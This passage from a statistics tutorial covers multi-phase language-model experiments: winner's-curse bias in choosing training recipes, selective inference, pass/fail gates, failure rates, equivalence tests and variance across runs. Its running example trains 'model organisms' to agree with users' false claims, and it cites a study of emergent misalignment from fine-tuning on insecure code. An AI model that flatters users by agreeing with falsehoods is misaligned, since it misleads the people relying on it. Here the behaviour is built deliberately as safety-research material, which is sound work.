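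The alternative is to condition on the selection, as in the example with the cutoff of 2.41. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, shows that for independent candidates this gives a simple test in which the winner passes if its p-value is at most 0.05 times the second smallest. If the candidates have no effect, the smallest p-value is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the second smallest, so the winner has a 5 percent chance of passing.

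If the winner has a p-value of 0.02 and the runner-up 0.5, the winner passes, because 0.02 is below 0.025. But with p-values of 0.004 and 0.03, the winner fails, although 0.004 would pass an ordinary correction for six tests. The test is weak when the runner-up is close, which is a drawback in a recipe search because several candidates are often good. The p-values must also reflect run-to-run variation, so a team with one run per recipe cannot calculate them without an outside estimate of *σ*.

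### What each remedy removes

Collecting new data after choosing the recipe is usually easier. The data can come from new prompts or new runs, each of which removes a different kind of luck.

Without any further training, the team can test the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts and ignore its old score, which luck may have raised. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, measured this effect in two experiments by repeatedly choosing the best of three checkpoints on 256 test items. On average, the winner scored higher on those items than on independent ones, by 1.7 points in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second.

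Testing on fresh prompts, however many, cannot remove luck in the training run. With 50,000 prompts, the team in the agreement study could estimate the checkpoint's rate with a standard error of 0.2 points, but that rate could still be 4 points above the recipe's average.

**Fresh runs** remove the bias caused by luck in the original run. The team trains the winning recipe again with new seeds and averages only the new results. With *σ* at 3 points, the average of four new runs has a standard error of 1.5 points from run-to-run variation. Including the original run would add back about 0.8 points of bias (its 3.8-point bias divided by five runs). Some tests can validly combine selection and confirmation data, but a plain average can't.

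If the team takes the best of the four new checkpoints into the next phase, it has selected again, and the expected excess is 3.1 points. It should use all four or fix the choice in advance, for example by taking the first seed. A team that only wants to make a claim about one checkpoint can keep the original winner and test it on fresh prompts.

Testing fresh runs on the old prompts can still overestimate how well a recipe works, because the search favours recipes that do unusually well on those particular 200 prompts every time they are run. Using **fresh runs and fresh prompts** together removes this bias and adds little compute, since evaluation usually takes much less than training.

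**Data splitting** means setting aside part of the existing data for testing before choosing a recipe. The team could choose a recipe on 100 of its prompts and test it on the other 100. This protects against the same luck that fresh prompts do, but leaves less data for each step. Splitting runs is impossible when each recipe has only one, as Neufeld and colleagues point out for any problem with a single observation per candidate. It also uses runs inefficiently. Running six recipes twice each takes 12 runs and leaves only one for testing the winner. With the same 12 runs, the team could run each recipe once and then test the winner with six new runs.

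**Data thinning** splits a single score into two independent parts by adding random noise. If *Y* is normal with a known standard deviation *σ*, the team draws a random number *ζ* with mean zero and variance *σ*²/4, and calculates

*Y*₁ = *Y*/2 + *ζ* and *Y*₂ = *Y*/2 − *ζ*.

The covariance of the two parts is *σ*²/4 − *σ*²/4 = 0, so they are independent if the data are normal. The team chooses a recipe using *Y*₁ and tests it using *Y*₂. For example, if a recipe scored 31 percent and *ζ* is 1 point, the two parts are 16.5 and 14.5, and doubling them gives scores of 33 and 29 percent.

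The method needs no new training, but each doubled score has a standard deviation of 4.2 points instead of 3. It also requires the team to know *σ*. If the team assumes 3 points and the true value is 4, the two parts have a correlation of 0.28, and some of the luck in the selection score carries over to the test score. One run per recipe provides no estimate of *σ*, so the method is least dependable where it would save the most training.

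**Simulating the selection** is an option when the rule is too complicated for a formula. Markovic, Taylor and Taylor (2019), in *Inference after black box selection*, change the data slightly many times, apply the selection rule each time, and record whether it makes the same choice. From these records they estimate *s*(*x*), the probability of that choice when the test statistic equals *x*. The corrected distribution of the statistic is proportional to

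*φ*(*x*; *μ*, *σ*²) · *s*(*x*),

the ordinary normal density multiplied by the selection probability. In the example from Fithian and colleagues, *s*(*x*) is 1 when the absolute value of *x* exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, which leads to the cutoff of 2.41.

Liu, Markovic-Voronov and Taylor (2023), in *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping*, create the new datasets by resampling the original one. One of their examples has the same design as the agreement study: a clinical trial tries several treatments, then tests only the best one on more patients. The method needs a selection rule that a computer can repeat, so Liu and colleagues exclude subjective choices by researchers, which would rule out keeping a recipe because its answers looked most natural. A team with one run per recipe can resample its prompts but not its runs, so the simulation would leave out random variation between runs.

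| Remedy | Luck in the prompts | Luck in the run | Cost to the agreement study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts | Removed | Remains | New answers only |
| Fresh runs on the old prompts | Partly remains | Removed | About four training runs |
| Fresh runs and fresh prompts | Removed | Removed | About four training runs and new answers |
| Splitting the prompts | Removed | Remains | Fewer prompts for each step |
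| Thinning the scores | Removed if *σ* includes it | Removed if *σ* includes it | Noisier scores, and a reliable value for *σ* |
| Simulating the selection | Removed if simulated | Removed if simulated | Computing time, a written rule and several runs per recipe |

Fresh runs with fresh prompts are the best default for testing a claim about a recipe, because they rely on the fewest assumptions and the later phases need new checkpoints anyway.

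### Screening recipes in stages

A team with many candidate recipes does not have enough compute to run all of them repeatedly. With 24 runs, it could try 24 recipes once each or six recipes four times each. If all the recipes are equally good, the winner's average score will be about 5.8 points too high with 24 recipes and 1.9 points too high with six. Trying more recipes makes the team more likely to include an excellent one, but also more likely to fail to select it.

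A compromise is to screen candidates using little compute and then repeat the runs of the most promising ones. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, tested this approach in 613 short training runs of small language models. The first stage varied five settings, such as model depth and batch size, with two values each. It used 16 of the 32 possible combinations, chosen so that each value of each setting appeared in eight of them.

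This design is efficient because every run provides information about every setting. If *σ* is 3 points, the difference between two averages of eight runs has a standard error of 1.5 points. Comparing a baseline with five variants, each changing one setting, would take 18 runs at three per recipe, and the standard error of each difference would be 2.4 points. The saving depends on the settings having largely separate effects. The design does not help when the candidates are unrelated recipes without a shared set of adjustable parts.

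In the first screen, with one seed and two minutes of training, changing how long the learning rate declines at the end of training appeared to raise the model's prediction error by 0.045. With five seeds per recipe, the effect was 0.005 after five minutes (95 percent interval −0.009 to 0.020) and −0.001 after ten. Chavarro Polania concludes that the reruns did not reproduce the early effect. But the reruns used longer training as well as more seeds, and the other four effects also shrank, the largest from 0.185 to 0.082 and then to 0.035. Longer training may therefore explain part of the change.

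A short screen is useful for discarding recipes that do badly by a wide margin, but it is a poor guide to which of the rest will be best at full length. Chen and colleagues tracked the effect of training order for four pairs of skills, and in all four the effect changed sign within a single run.

For the agreement study, a staged plan might look like this:

1. Run each of the six recipes once at full length and keep the best two.
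2. Run these two three more times each, and choose between them using only the new runs.
3. Run the chosen recipe four more times and test the new checkpoints on fresh prompts.

This takes 16 training runs. The third step is necessary because the second also selects among recipes, though the selection is much milder. A pass mark between phases also selects lucky results, even with a single recipe. If the budget allows, the team can carry both finalists through the later phases, which would also show whether the later results depend on the recipe.

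### When reusing the selection data is safe

In one common situation, selection makes a later test stricter. Chen and Li consider a developer who picks the best of several checkpoints on a set of test items, trains it further and tests whether the updated model is better than the old one. The estimated gain is the new score minus the old score. Selection has inflated the old score, so the gain usually looks too small, and a useless update is less likely to pass.

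Reusing the old items also takes half as many new evaluations per comparison, because the developer already has the old model's answers. With 256 new evaluations, the developer gets 256 comparisons on the old items but only 128 on fresh items, which both models have to answer.

The test counts the items that only the new model gets right, *b*, and those that only the old model gets right, *c*. If the update is no better, each of these items favours the new model with probability at most one half. The p-value is therefore the probability of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.021 for *b* = 15 and *c* = 5.

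Chen and Li prove that the false-approval rate stays at or below 5 percent, whichever checkpoint won the selection, under these conditions:

- The test items are independent draws from one distribution, and so are any fresh items that the developer adds.
- Every answer is simply right or wrong, and the selection and the later test use the same scoring.
- The developer picks the checkpoint with the most right answers and has a fixed rule for ties.
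- The developer fixes the data, settings and seed of each possible update, and the size of the test, before looking at the selection scores.

The proof holds even if the candidates make the same mistakes on the same items, as checkpoints from one base model often do. If an item changes from one that only the old model gets right to one that only the new model gets right, the old model loses a point and becomes less likely to have won the selection. Knowing that the old model did win therefore shifts the odds against the new model.

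The guarantee can fail if any of the conditions is not met. Chen and Li construct a case with 19 items in which the developer has two possible updates, neither better than the old model, and tests the one that scores higher on the reused items. The false-approval rate is then 5.3 percent. Choosing the original checkpoint by a measure other than the one used in the test can produce the same error rate. These excesses are small, but dependent items can cause larger ones. If five items all improve together one time in ten and all get worse otherwise, the test approves the update 10 percent of the time, even though the update is much worse on average. The theorem covers only a single update, so errors can accumulate over a series.

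In practice, reusing items mostly saved resources. In two experiments planned in advance, Chen and Li found almost no difference in final accuracy between reused and fresh items (+0.23 and −0.22 points). Of 112 earlier cases, all real improvements, 88 percent passed the test with reused items and 77 percent passed the test with fresh items.

This exception does not apply to phase 2 of the agreement study, where the team subtracts the control's score from the winner's, so the winner's luck inflates the difference. The same problem arises if a later phase tests whether safety training reduces the behaviour, because the drop is measured from an old rate that selection has inflated. If the team used the original 31 percent as the old rate and measured the retrained model on new prompts, it would find a drop of about 3 points even if the safety training had done nothing. It should measure both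 rates on the same fresh prompts.

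## Deciding whether a phase has passed

Once a team has chosen a recipe, it has to decide whether the result is good enough to carry into the next phase. A gate is a rule for making that decision that the team sets before seeing the data. For example, the gate after phase 2 of the agreement study might require an agreement rate of at least 25 percent, 5 percentage points above the control.

The original checkpoint passes with 28 percent. Four fresh runs of the same recipe scored 16, 19, 23 and 26 percent, and only one of them passes. The original checkpoint's pass is enough if every later phase uses that checkpoint and every claim is about it. A claim about the recipe requires knowing how often its runs pass.

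### How often a recipe fails

Published documentation almost never states how often a fine-tuning run fails. Choi and colleagues surveyed model cards for the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, by examining the top 100 and a random 200 of the rest. In the random group, 65 percent of the cards listed the training hyperparameters, 73 percent gave evaluation scores, and 56 percent listed the random seed (usually 42, the training software's default). No card in either group gave a failure rate. Two cards disclosed that the released model was the best of three runs, but reported only that run.

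The researchers then tested whether the usual summaries of repeated runs could fill the gap. They trained nine models to detect fabricated answers, using four amounts of training data for each, and ran each of these 36 recipes 59 times. A run failed if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on genuine and fabricated answers) was below 0.70. They set the tolerable failure rate at 10 percent and used each summary as a pass/fail test.

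| A recipe passes if | Passed after 5 runs | Passed after 59 runs | Passes followed by too many failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 48% |
| The median is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 48% |
| The lower bootstrap limit of the mean is at least 0.70 | 25 | 27 | 46% |
| The mean minus two standard deviations is at least 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 4% |
| At most 10% of the runs failed | 19 | 12 | 9% |
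| The upper limit on the failure rate is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0.6% |

For the last column, the researchers repeatedly split each recipe's runs at random, applied the rule to 29 of them and counted failures in the other 30. (The bootstrap estimates how much a mean would vary by resampling the scores many times.)

The first three rules do badly because they describe the centre of the distribution, and more runs only estimate that centre more precisely. The recipe with 12 failures in 59 runs has a mean of 0.88, well above the bar, although almost none of its runs scored near 0.88. Subtracting two standard deviations works better with many runs. With only five runs, the sample often contains no collapsed run, so the standard deviation is too small.

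The rule in the last row is the one that Choi and colleagues propose for a "recipe card", an addition to the model card. If a recipe fails with probability *β*, then *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *β*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *β* that makes this probability 0.05:

*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With no failures, the limit *U* is 63 percent after 3 runs, 45 percent after 5, 26 percent after 10 and 5 percent after 59. When *k* runs fail, *U* is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of 0.05. For example, one failure in five runs gives a limit of 66 percent.

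A recipe card uses 90 percent confidence by default, which replaces 0.05 with 0.10. The team fixes the bar, the tolerance, the confidence level and the number of runs in advance, and counts every run. If *U* is no higher than the tolerance, the verdict is "established". Otherwise, it is "not established". With a 10 percent tolerance, the team needs at least 22 runs, as mentioned earlier, and with only 22, none may fail. With 59 runs, up to two may fail.

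The rule is so strict that a recipe with a true failure rate of 5 percent has only a 43 percent chance of an "established" verdict after 59 runs, and would need 128 runs for an 80 percent chance. A verdict of "not established" can therefore be a reason to do more runs, as when ten runs produce no failures, or to change the recipe, as when twelve of 59 runs fail.

The result also applies only to the exact training recipe and passing bar. One model that never failed in 59 runs failed in 20 of 29 when trained on a related task about dialogue. The experiments mostly used classifiers, many of them small, so failures may be more or less common among model organisms, but the formula holds either way.

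Few teams have the budget for 59 runs of a large model. If a team does five runs and all of them pass, it can still report that result and add that the failure rate could be as high as 45 percent. It can also make a claim about the recipe's average, which requires fewer runs but doesn't show how often a run will fail. In the agreement study, three of four runs failed, which is enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least a quarter of the recipe's runs fail.

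### Gates that stop good programs

A gate can also be too hard to pass. Suppose a good recipe produces checkpoints whose true agreement rates average 28 percent, and a useless recipe produces checkpoints whose rates average 20 percent, both with a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points. The team tests each checkpoint on 500 prompts against the 25 percent bar. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chances of passing are as follows.

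| Gate | Good recipe passes | Useless recipe passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run reaches 25% | 80% | 8% |
| All four runs reach 25% | 40% | Less than 0.01% |
| At least three of four runs reach 25% | 81% | 0.2% |
| The average of four runs reaches 25% | 95% | 0.2% |

Requiring all four runs to pass would reject the good recipe more than half the time. Gating on the average across runs is the best of these gates for a claim about the average. It would not support a claim that at most one run in ten has a true rate below 25 percent, because about 16 percent of the good recipe's checkpoints do.

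Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, describe two research campaigns that ended at gates like this, before the researchers could test whether a language model can judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. Both campaigns first required the judge to give stable answers. In the first, repeated rankings had to correlate at 0.90 or more, but the correlation was 0.40. In the second, identical requests sent the next day had to reach an agreement of 0.99, but they reached 0.78.

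The gates detected a real fault, since a judge this unstable could not have supported reliable conclusions. The mistake was to fix the thresholds before measuring the judge's stability. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2 percent of the study's requests would have shown that neither threshold could be met. They recommend running a pilot and simulating how often the gate would pass before fixing the threshold.

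A team can also test its gate on cases where it knows the right answer. *ATTUNE* (2026), which describes a system for speeding up language model training, includes such a test for a gate that checks whether a faster setup still trains the model correctly. The gate passed all 460 legitimate runs, so if these were independent, the 95 percent upper limit on its false alarm rate is 0.65 percent. It caught every fault in the configuration and in the code that computes the model's outputs, but missed all nine faults of other kinds, so a pass is no evidence against faults like those nine. A similar test of an installation gate could use the base model, several controls and some organisms that clearly show the behaviour.

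### Dropping the runs that failed

If a team drops the runs that failed a gate, its later results describe only the runs that passed, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose the team trains ten checkpoints with each of two recipes and measures how often the trained behaviour spreads to unrelated prompts. All ten runs of recipe A install the behaviour, and it spreads to 10 percent of those prompts. Only five runs of recipe B install it, with a spread of 12 percent, while the other five have a spread of 2 percent. Recipe B therefore has more spread than A among the runs that passed (12 percent against 10) but less among all runs (7 percent against 10).

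Social scientists face the same problem with manipulation checks, questions that test whether participants took in an experimental treatment, such as a news article. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had excluded participants based on these checks. They prove that excluding them can bias the results because the treatment may affect who fails.

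The problem remains even when failure rates are equal, because the failures themselves can differ. When Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons with 2,733 people, two versions of the article had similar failure rates (6.4 and 7.5 percent), but different kinds of people failed in each. Two recipes could likewise both fail in three runs out of ten, one because its checkpoints learned too little and the other because its checkpoints collapsed into repetition.

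The remedy is to compare all participants, including those who failed the check, in what statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. Aronow and colleagues also derive limits for the effect among people who would pass the check under every treatment. These limits are uninformative if, for example, half the participants fail under each of two treatments. They also suit training runs less well than people, because two runs that share a seed but use different recipes may have nothing else in common.

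A check may give the wrong result. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalyses an experiment that gave people advice on recognising false news. About 82 percent of those who received the advice passed each of three comprehension questions, but only 66 percent passed all three. The paper estimates that more than 66 percent took in the advice. Its method corrects for such errors if there are at least three checks whose errors are independent. Three sets of prompts scored by the same judge would probably not meet this condition.

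A team can legitimately drop failed runs when it wants to make a claim only about models that have the behaviour, for instance because it needs them to test a detection tool. It should then describe the result as holding "among runs that passed the gate" and report how many runs it made and how many failed.

In the other situation, the gate comes before the comparison. A team could make two copies of every checkpoint that passed, then give one copy safety training and the other ordinary training. The gate cannot bias the comparison between the groups, because each checkpoint is in both. Aronow and colleagues make the same exception for checks that come before the treatment. The conclusion still applies only to checkpoints that passed.

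### Trying again until the gate passes

Retraining until a checkpoint passes is another form of best-of-several selection. If one run in five passes, a team that tries up to five times has a 67 percent chance of getting a pass. The checkpoint may be usable if it passes again on fresh prompts, but the recipe fails four times in five. The team should report every attempt and limit its claim to the checkpoint.

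Adding runs after a "not established" verdict is legitimate if the team planned for it. The team could wrongly approve the recipe at each verdict, and Choi and colleagues show that the overall chance of a wrong approval is at most the sum of the chances at each verdict. A team that allows 10 percent overall can allow 5 percent for each of two verdicts. The team then needs at least 29 runs without a failure, instead of 22, to approve the recipe at the first verdict.

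Sometimes the gate itself needs changing. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), about a system that learns exceptions to a general rule, reports that the original gate lowered accuracy in the first run. The researchers compared sixteen alternative settings on new data reserved for this purpose. Before starting, they had committed to limiting false alarms to 5 percent and choosing the strictest setting among those with nearly the best accuracy. This is a sound way to revise a gate, unlike lowering the threshold from 25 to 22 percent because a checkpoint scored 23. In that case, the team could still continue with the checkpoint and report that it failed the original gate.

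### Significance, effect size and equivalence

The simplest gate is a test of whether the difference from the control is statistically significant, but the result depends heavily on the number of prompts. If one model agrees with 21 percent of false claims and the other with 20 percent, the difference is far from significant with 500 prompts per model. With 20,000 prompts per model, the p-value is about 0.01, yet a one-point difference is probably still too small to be useful in any later phase.

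An effect-size gate requires a minimum difference, such as 5 points, and the team has to decide how to treat uncertainty in the estimate. If only the estimate has to reach the minimum, a checkpoint whose true difference is exactly 5 points passes half the time. In phase 2 of the agreement study, the estimate was 8 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 13. The phase passes if only the estimate has to reach 5 points, but fails if the whole interval has to.

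The choice of comparison matters as much as the threshold. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and separately on the same code presented as teaching material. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned, which could look like misalignment had been successfully installed. But the versions trained on the teaching material reached 4.5 to 8.0 percent. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) guards against this kind of misreading with a gate that requires the change to be statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

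A gate can also require consistency between runs. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (Shoeibi and Yousefi, 2026) compared three models of gene activity with a simpler method, using five seeds. To be rated "strong", the top category, a model had to improve the share of variation explained by at least 0.02 on average and by more than 0.02 in at least four of the five runs. The best model's average improvement was 0.029 on one dataset, but it did not meet the requirement for individual runs, so it was rated "partial". Two models that did worse than the simpler method received the same rating because beating a random control was enough, which shows that an intermediate category is useful only if it also has a meaningful minimum requirement.

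A team uses an equivalence gate to show that two models are alike, for example that two versions of an organism show the behaviour equally often before a detection test. A non-significant difference is not enough to show this. Suppose that, on 200 prompts each, one version agrees with 28 percent and the other with 22 percent. The p-value is 0.17, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −2 to 14 points, so the versions could be nearly identical or very different.

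Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* shows how much harm such a gate can do. Economists often estimate a policy's effect by comparing two groups over time, assuming that both would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Many check for a significant difference in trends before the policy and carry on if they find none. Roth simulated this procedure for twelve published studies, with a difference in trends that the check would miss half the time. In the worst case, the 95 percent interval contained the true effect only 24 percent of the time. The bias was often worse in the datasets that passed the check, because they were a selected sample.

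To test for equivalence, the team first declares a margin, the largest difference it considers unimportant. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below minus the margin. Both tests pass at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. In the example above, this interval runs from −1 to 13 points. It extends beyond a 5-point margin, so the team can't conclude that the two versions are equivalent, and it includes zero, so the team can't conclude that they differ either.

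Comparisons very often show neither equivalence nor a significant difference. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed versions, using a 2-point margin. This was the result for 69 percent of comparisons in the older of two collections and 78 percent in the newer one. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a margin declared in advance.

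If both models answer the same prompts and give different results on a share *d* of them, the number of prompts required for a margin *m* is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² *d* / *m*².

This gives an 80 percent chance of passing when the models are truly equal. (Singh uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives an 80 percent chance of passing each one-sided test but only a 60 percent chance of passing both.) With *d* at 20 percent and a 5-point margin, the team needs about 690 prompts to show that two checkpoints are alike. To show that two recipes are alike when the run-to-run standard deviation is 3 points, it needs at least seven runs of each, even with unlimited prompts.

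A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well language models solve puzzles in English and in Korean, with a margin of 10 points. All twelve models tested passed, although four showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points. Passing does not show that 10 points is a reasonable margin. In a study with several phases, the margin should be small enough that a difference of that size would not noticeably change the later result. If the team cannot justify a margin, it can report the narrowest one that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, so that readers can judge it.

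Most installation gates need more than one kind of test. One checks that the target behaviour shows a minimum effect, and another checks that side effects haven't degraded the model beyond a set limit. Wang and colleagues express this as making the behaviour as frequent as possible while keeping every other measure, such as chat quality, above a fixed minimum.

### After a failed gate

The cleanest response to a failed gate is to stop and report the failure. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) set three conditions for training a model further: a stable test system, complete baseline results, and at least 100 verified training examples. The project met the first two but not the third, so the researchers skipped the training and published the evidence for that decision.

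When a gate fails, the later hypothesis remains untested. If fine-tuning never produced the agreement, finding no spread in phase 3 would not show that agreement stays within medicine. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) handles this well. One of its models failed the gate on all three benchmarks, and the results table lists those cases as "not tested" rather than as negative findings.

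Continuing can still be worthwhile if the next phase needs few resources or could help explain the failure. The team should then label the later results exploratory, report the failed gate beside them, and treat anything interesting as a hypothesis for a new study. The plan for *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) ruled out using secondary results to make up for a failed main test. The main test did fail, and the researchers presented the remaining analyses as descriptions of a null result.

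In the agreement study, the recipe failed its gate because three of four fresh runs fell short. The team could continue to phases 3 and 4 with the original checkpoint and limit its claims to that checkpoint. If the team changes the recipe instead, it must restart from phase 1, with new runs and new prompts for the gate.

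## Carrying uncertainty about the recipe into later tests

Suppose the team in the agreement study continues to phase 3 with its original checkpoint. The team gives the checkpoint and the control 300 prompts with mistaken claims about history, law and cooking. The checkpoint agrees with 24 percent of them and the control with 14 percent, a difference of 0.10. If the answers are independent, the standard error is 0.032 and the p-value is about 0.002.

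This standard error covers only the chance variation from sampling prompts. For a wider claim, the phase 3 calculation must also include variation between runs and between recipes.

### A model with three sources of variation

The law of total variance makes this possible. If results fall into groups, their total variance is the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within groups:

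Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *G*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *G*)],

where *Y* is the result and *G* is the group. Answers belong to runs and runs belong to recipes, so the team can apply the law twice. The measured effect *D* is then

*D* = *δ* + *R* + *U* + *P*.

- *δ* is the average effect over a family of recipes.
- *R* is the difference between this recipe's average effect and *δ*.
- *U* is the luck of the two training runs, one for the organism and one for the control.
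- *P* is the luck of the prompts.

If the last three terms are independent, their variances add. The prompts contribute 0.0010, the square of 0.032. The team can estimate the variance between runs from the four fresh runs in phase 2. Their agreement rates had a variance of 0.0019, of which about 0.0003 comes from the limited number of prompts, leaving 0.0016. We assume that spread varies between runs as much as agreement does. The control is also a single run, so the variance between runs counts twice. Suppose the true effect has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between recipes, which is a variance of 0.0025.

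| Scope of the claim | Variance | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint against this control | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| This recipe | 0.0010 + 0.0032 | 0.065 | 0.12 |
| A family of recipes | 0.0010 + 0.0032 + 0.0025 | 0.082 | 0.22 |
| Several base models | The same, plus variance between base models | At least 0.082 | At least 0.22 |

The estimate is 0.10 in every row, and only the uncertainty changes. These figures also assume that the checkpoint is an ordinary run of its recipe. But the team chose it for its high score, which may have biased the estimate, and a larger standard error does not correct a bias.

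To make a claim about the family, the team could write five recipes and train four organisms and four controls with each. It then has 20 pairs, and it gives each pair 300 fresh prompts. The variance of the average effect is

0.0025/5 + 0.0032/20 + 0.0010/20 = 0.00071,

so the standard error is 0.027. If the average effect is still 0.10, it is 3.75 standard errors from zero. The team has to estimate the standard error from just five recipe averages, so it uses a t-test with four degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. A normal distribution would have given 0.0002, which would be far too optimistic with five recipes.

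The fresh prompts matter because, if all 20 pairs answered the same 300 prompts, up to 0.0010 of prompt variance could remain, raising the standard error to as much as 0.041. The t-test would not detect this, because the shared prompts would shift all five averages together.

### Why more answers do not help

Pseudoreplication, introduced in the first section, is a problem here because thousands of answers from one checkpoint are still only one training replicate. In this model, if the team asked 30,000 questions instead of 300, the standard error for the checkpoint would fall from 0.032 to 0.003, but the standard error for the recipe would fall only from 0.065 to 0.057.

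A team can make the same mistake in less obvious ways, such as saving ten checkpoints during one run, or drawing many overlapping samples from one model's activations, and counting each as an independent observation. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) shows this with 64 overlapping subsamples. Treating them as independent pushed the p-values far below 0.05, so the main analysis reports effect sizes at a higher level of the design instead.

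*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) follows a stricter rule and never counts bootstrap samples from within a checkpoint as extra training runs. Its three training seeds leave only two degrees of freedom, so its 95 percent intervals extend 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96. The extra width is fair because three runs reveal little about variation between runs.

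### Which phase to repeat

Many teams repeat part of their study, often the last phase because it requires the fewest resources. This reduces the variance that arises in that phase but not the variance from earlier phases.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how much the pretraining seed affects accuracy after fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two. The models' pretraining losses all fell within a 5 percent band, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from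 0.07 to 0.50.

To separate the effects of the two phases, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models with ten seeds each. The pretraining seed explained 73.6 percent of the variance. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs of the same model.

From these figures we can compare two ways to spend ten fine-tuning runs. If a team fine-tunes one pretrained model ten times, the results will appear to have a standard error of 0.021/√10, or 0.007. As an estimate for the pretraining recipe, however, their average has a standard error of 0.037, about five times as large. If the team instead fine-tunes ten pretrained models once each, the standard error is 0.013. (Pretraining ten models costs far more, which is why teams rarely do it.)

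The upstream differences were real properties of the models. Yang and Park trained two poor models to match a good model's internal activations, and their accuracy after fine-tuning rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training a poor model to match the good model's outputs instead did not help. These were tiny models on an artificial task, so the 73.6 percent figure does not transfer to a study of flattery in a large model, though the problem it illustrates still applies.

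*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (Nomura, 2026) shows how easily this problem can go unnoticed. Nomura trained very small models on piano music, then poetry, then ordinary prose. After three passes through the prose, these models had 17.5 percent lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than models that started from random weights (five seeds, p < 0.001).

But the five seeds varied only the language phases, and all five runs started from the same music checkpoint, from seed 42. The runs therefore show that this music checkpoint helps with language learning. For a claim about music training in general, the sample size is one. Nomura argues that the randomness in the language phase is what matters, but also lists the single music seed as a limitation.

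This probably doesn't undermine the main result, because music checkpoints would have to vary enormously for the true effect to be in the opposite direction. The improvement was 74 points of perplexity, and the standard deviation between language runs was about 5. In a separate experiment, Nomura trained six music checkpoints on different kinds and amounts of music, and all six beat the random start, by 4 to 13 percent.

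The smaller effects are less certain. When Nomura trained a larger model until it stopped improving, the advantage shrank to 5.5 percent, ranging from 1.5 to 8.9 percent across the five seeds (p = 0.017), with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If music checkpoints differed from one another by 2.5 points, the true standard error would be 2.9 points, and the effect would be less than two standard errors from zero. Nomura also concludes that larger models benefit from more music, based on differences of −3, +3 and +6 percent between two amounts of music at three model sizes. Each difference compares just one music checkpoint per amount, so run-to-run variation could explain part of the pattern.

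Other papers state more clearly which phase was repeated. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) notes that its two fine-tuning seeds measure variation in downstream training, "not additional independent pretraining or continuation". *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) reports two kinds of repeats in separate tables. For one, the researchers fine-tuned a single pretrained checkpoint three times. For the other, they pretrained three models and fine-tuned each once. The second design captures variation from both phases, so it better indicates what would happen if someone repeated the whole study.

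Collecting more data in the last phase sometimes does little to reduce the overall uncertainty. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliably benchmarks for AI agents rank the underlying language models, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised each benchmark's reliability by at most 0.097, because most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. In the agreement study, unlimited prompts would reduce the standard error for the family of recipes only from 0.082 to 0.075.

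### How large the variation is

A study needs more than one run to estimate run-to-run variance and more than one recipe to estimate variance between recipes. Otherwise, the team has to take these estimates from a pilot or earlier work. It can also calculate how much variance the result could have and still be significant. In phase 3, the effect of 0.10 stays significant at the 5 percent level if the total variance is below (0.10/1.96)², or 0.0026. Subtracting the prompt variance and dividing by two for the two arms gives a limit of 0.0008 per run, or a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The team can then judge whether its run-to-run variation is likely to be below that limit.

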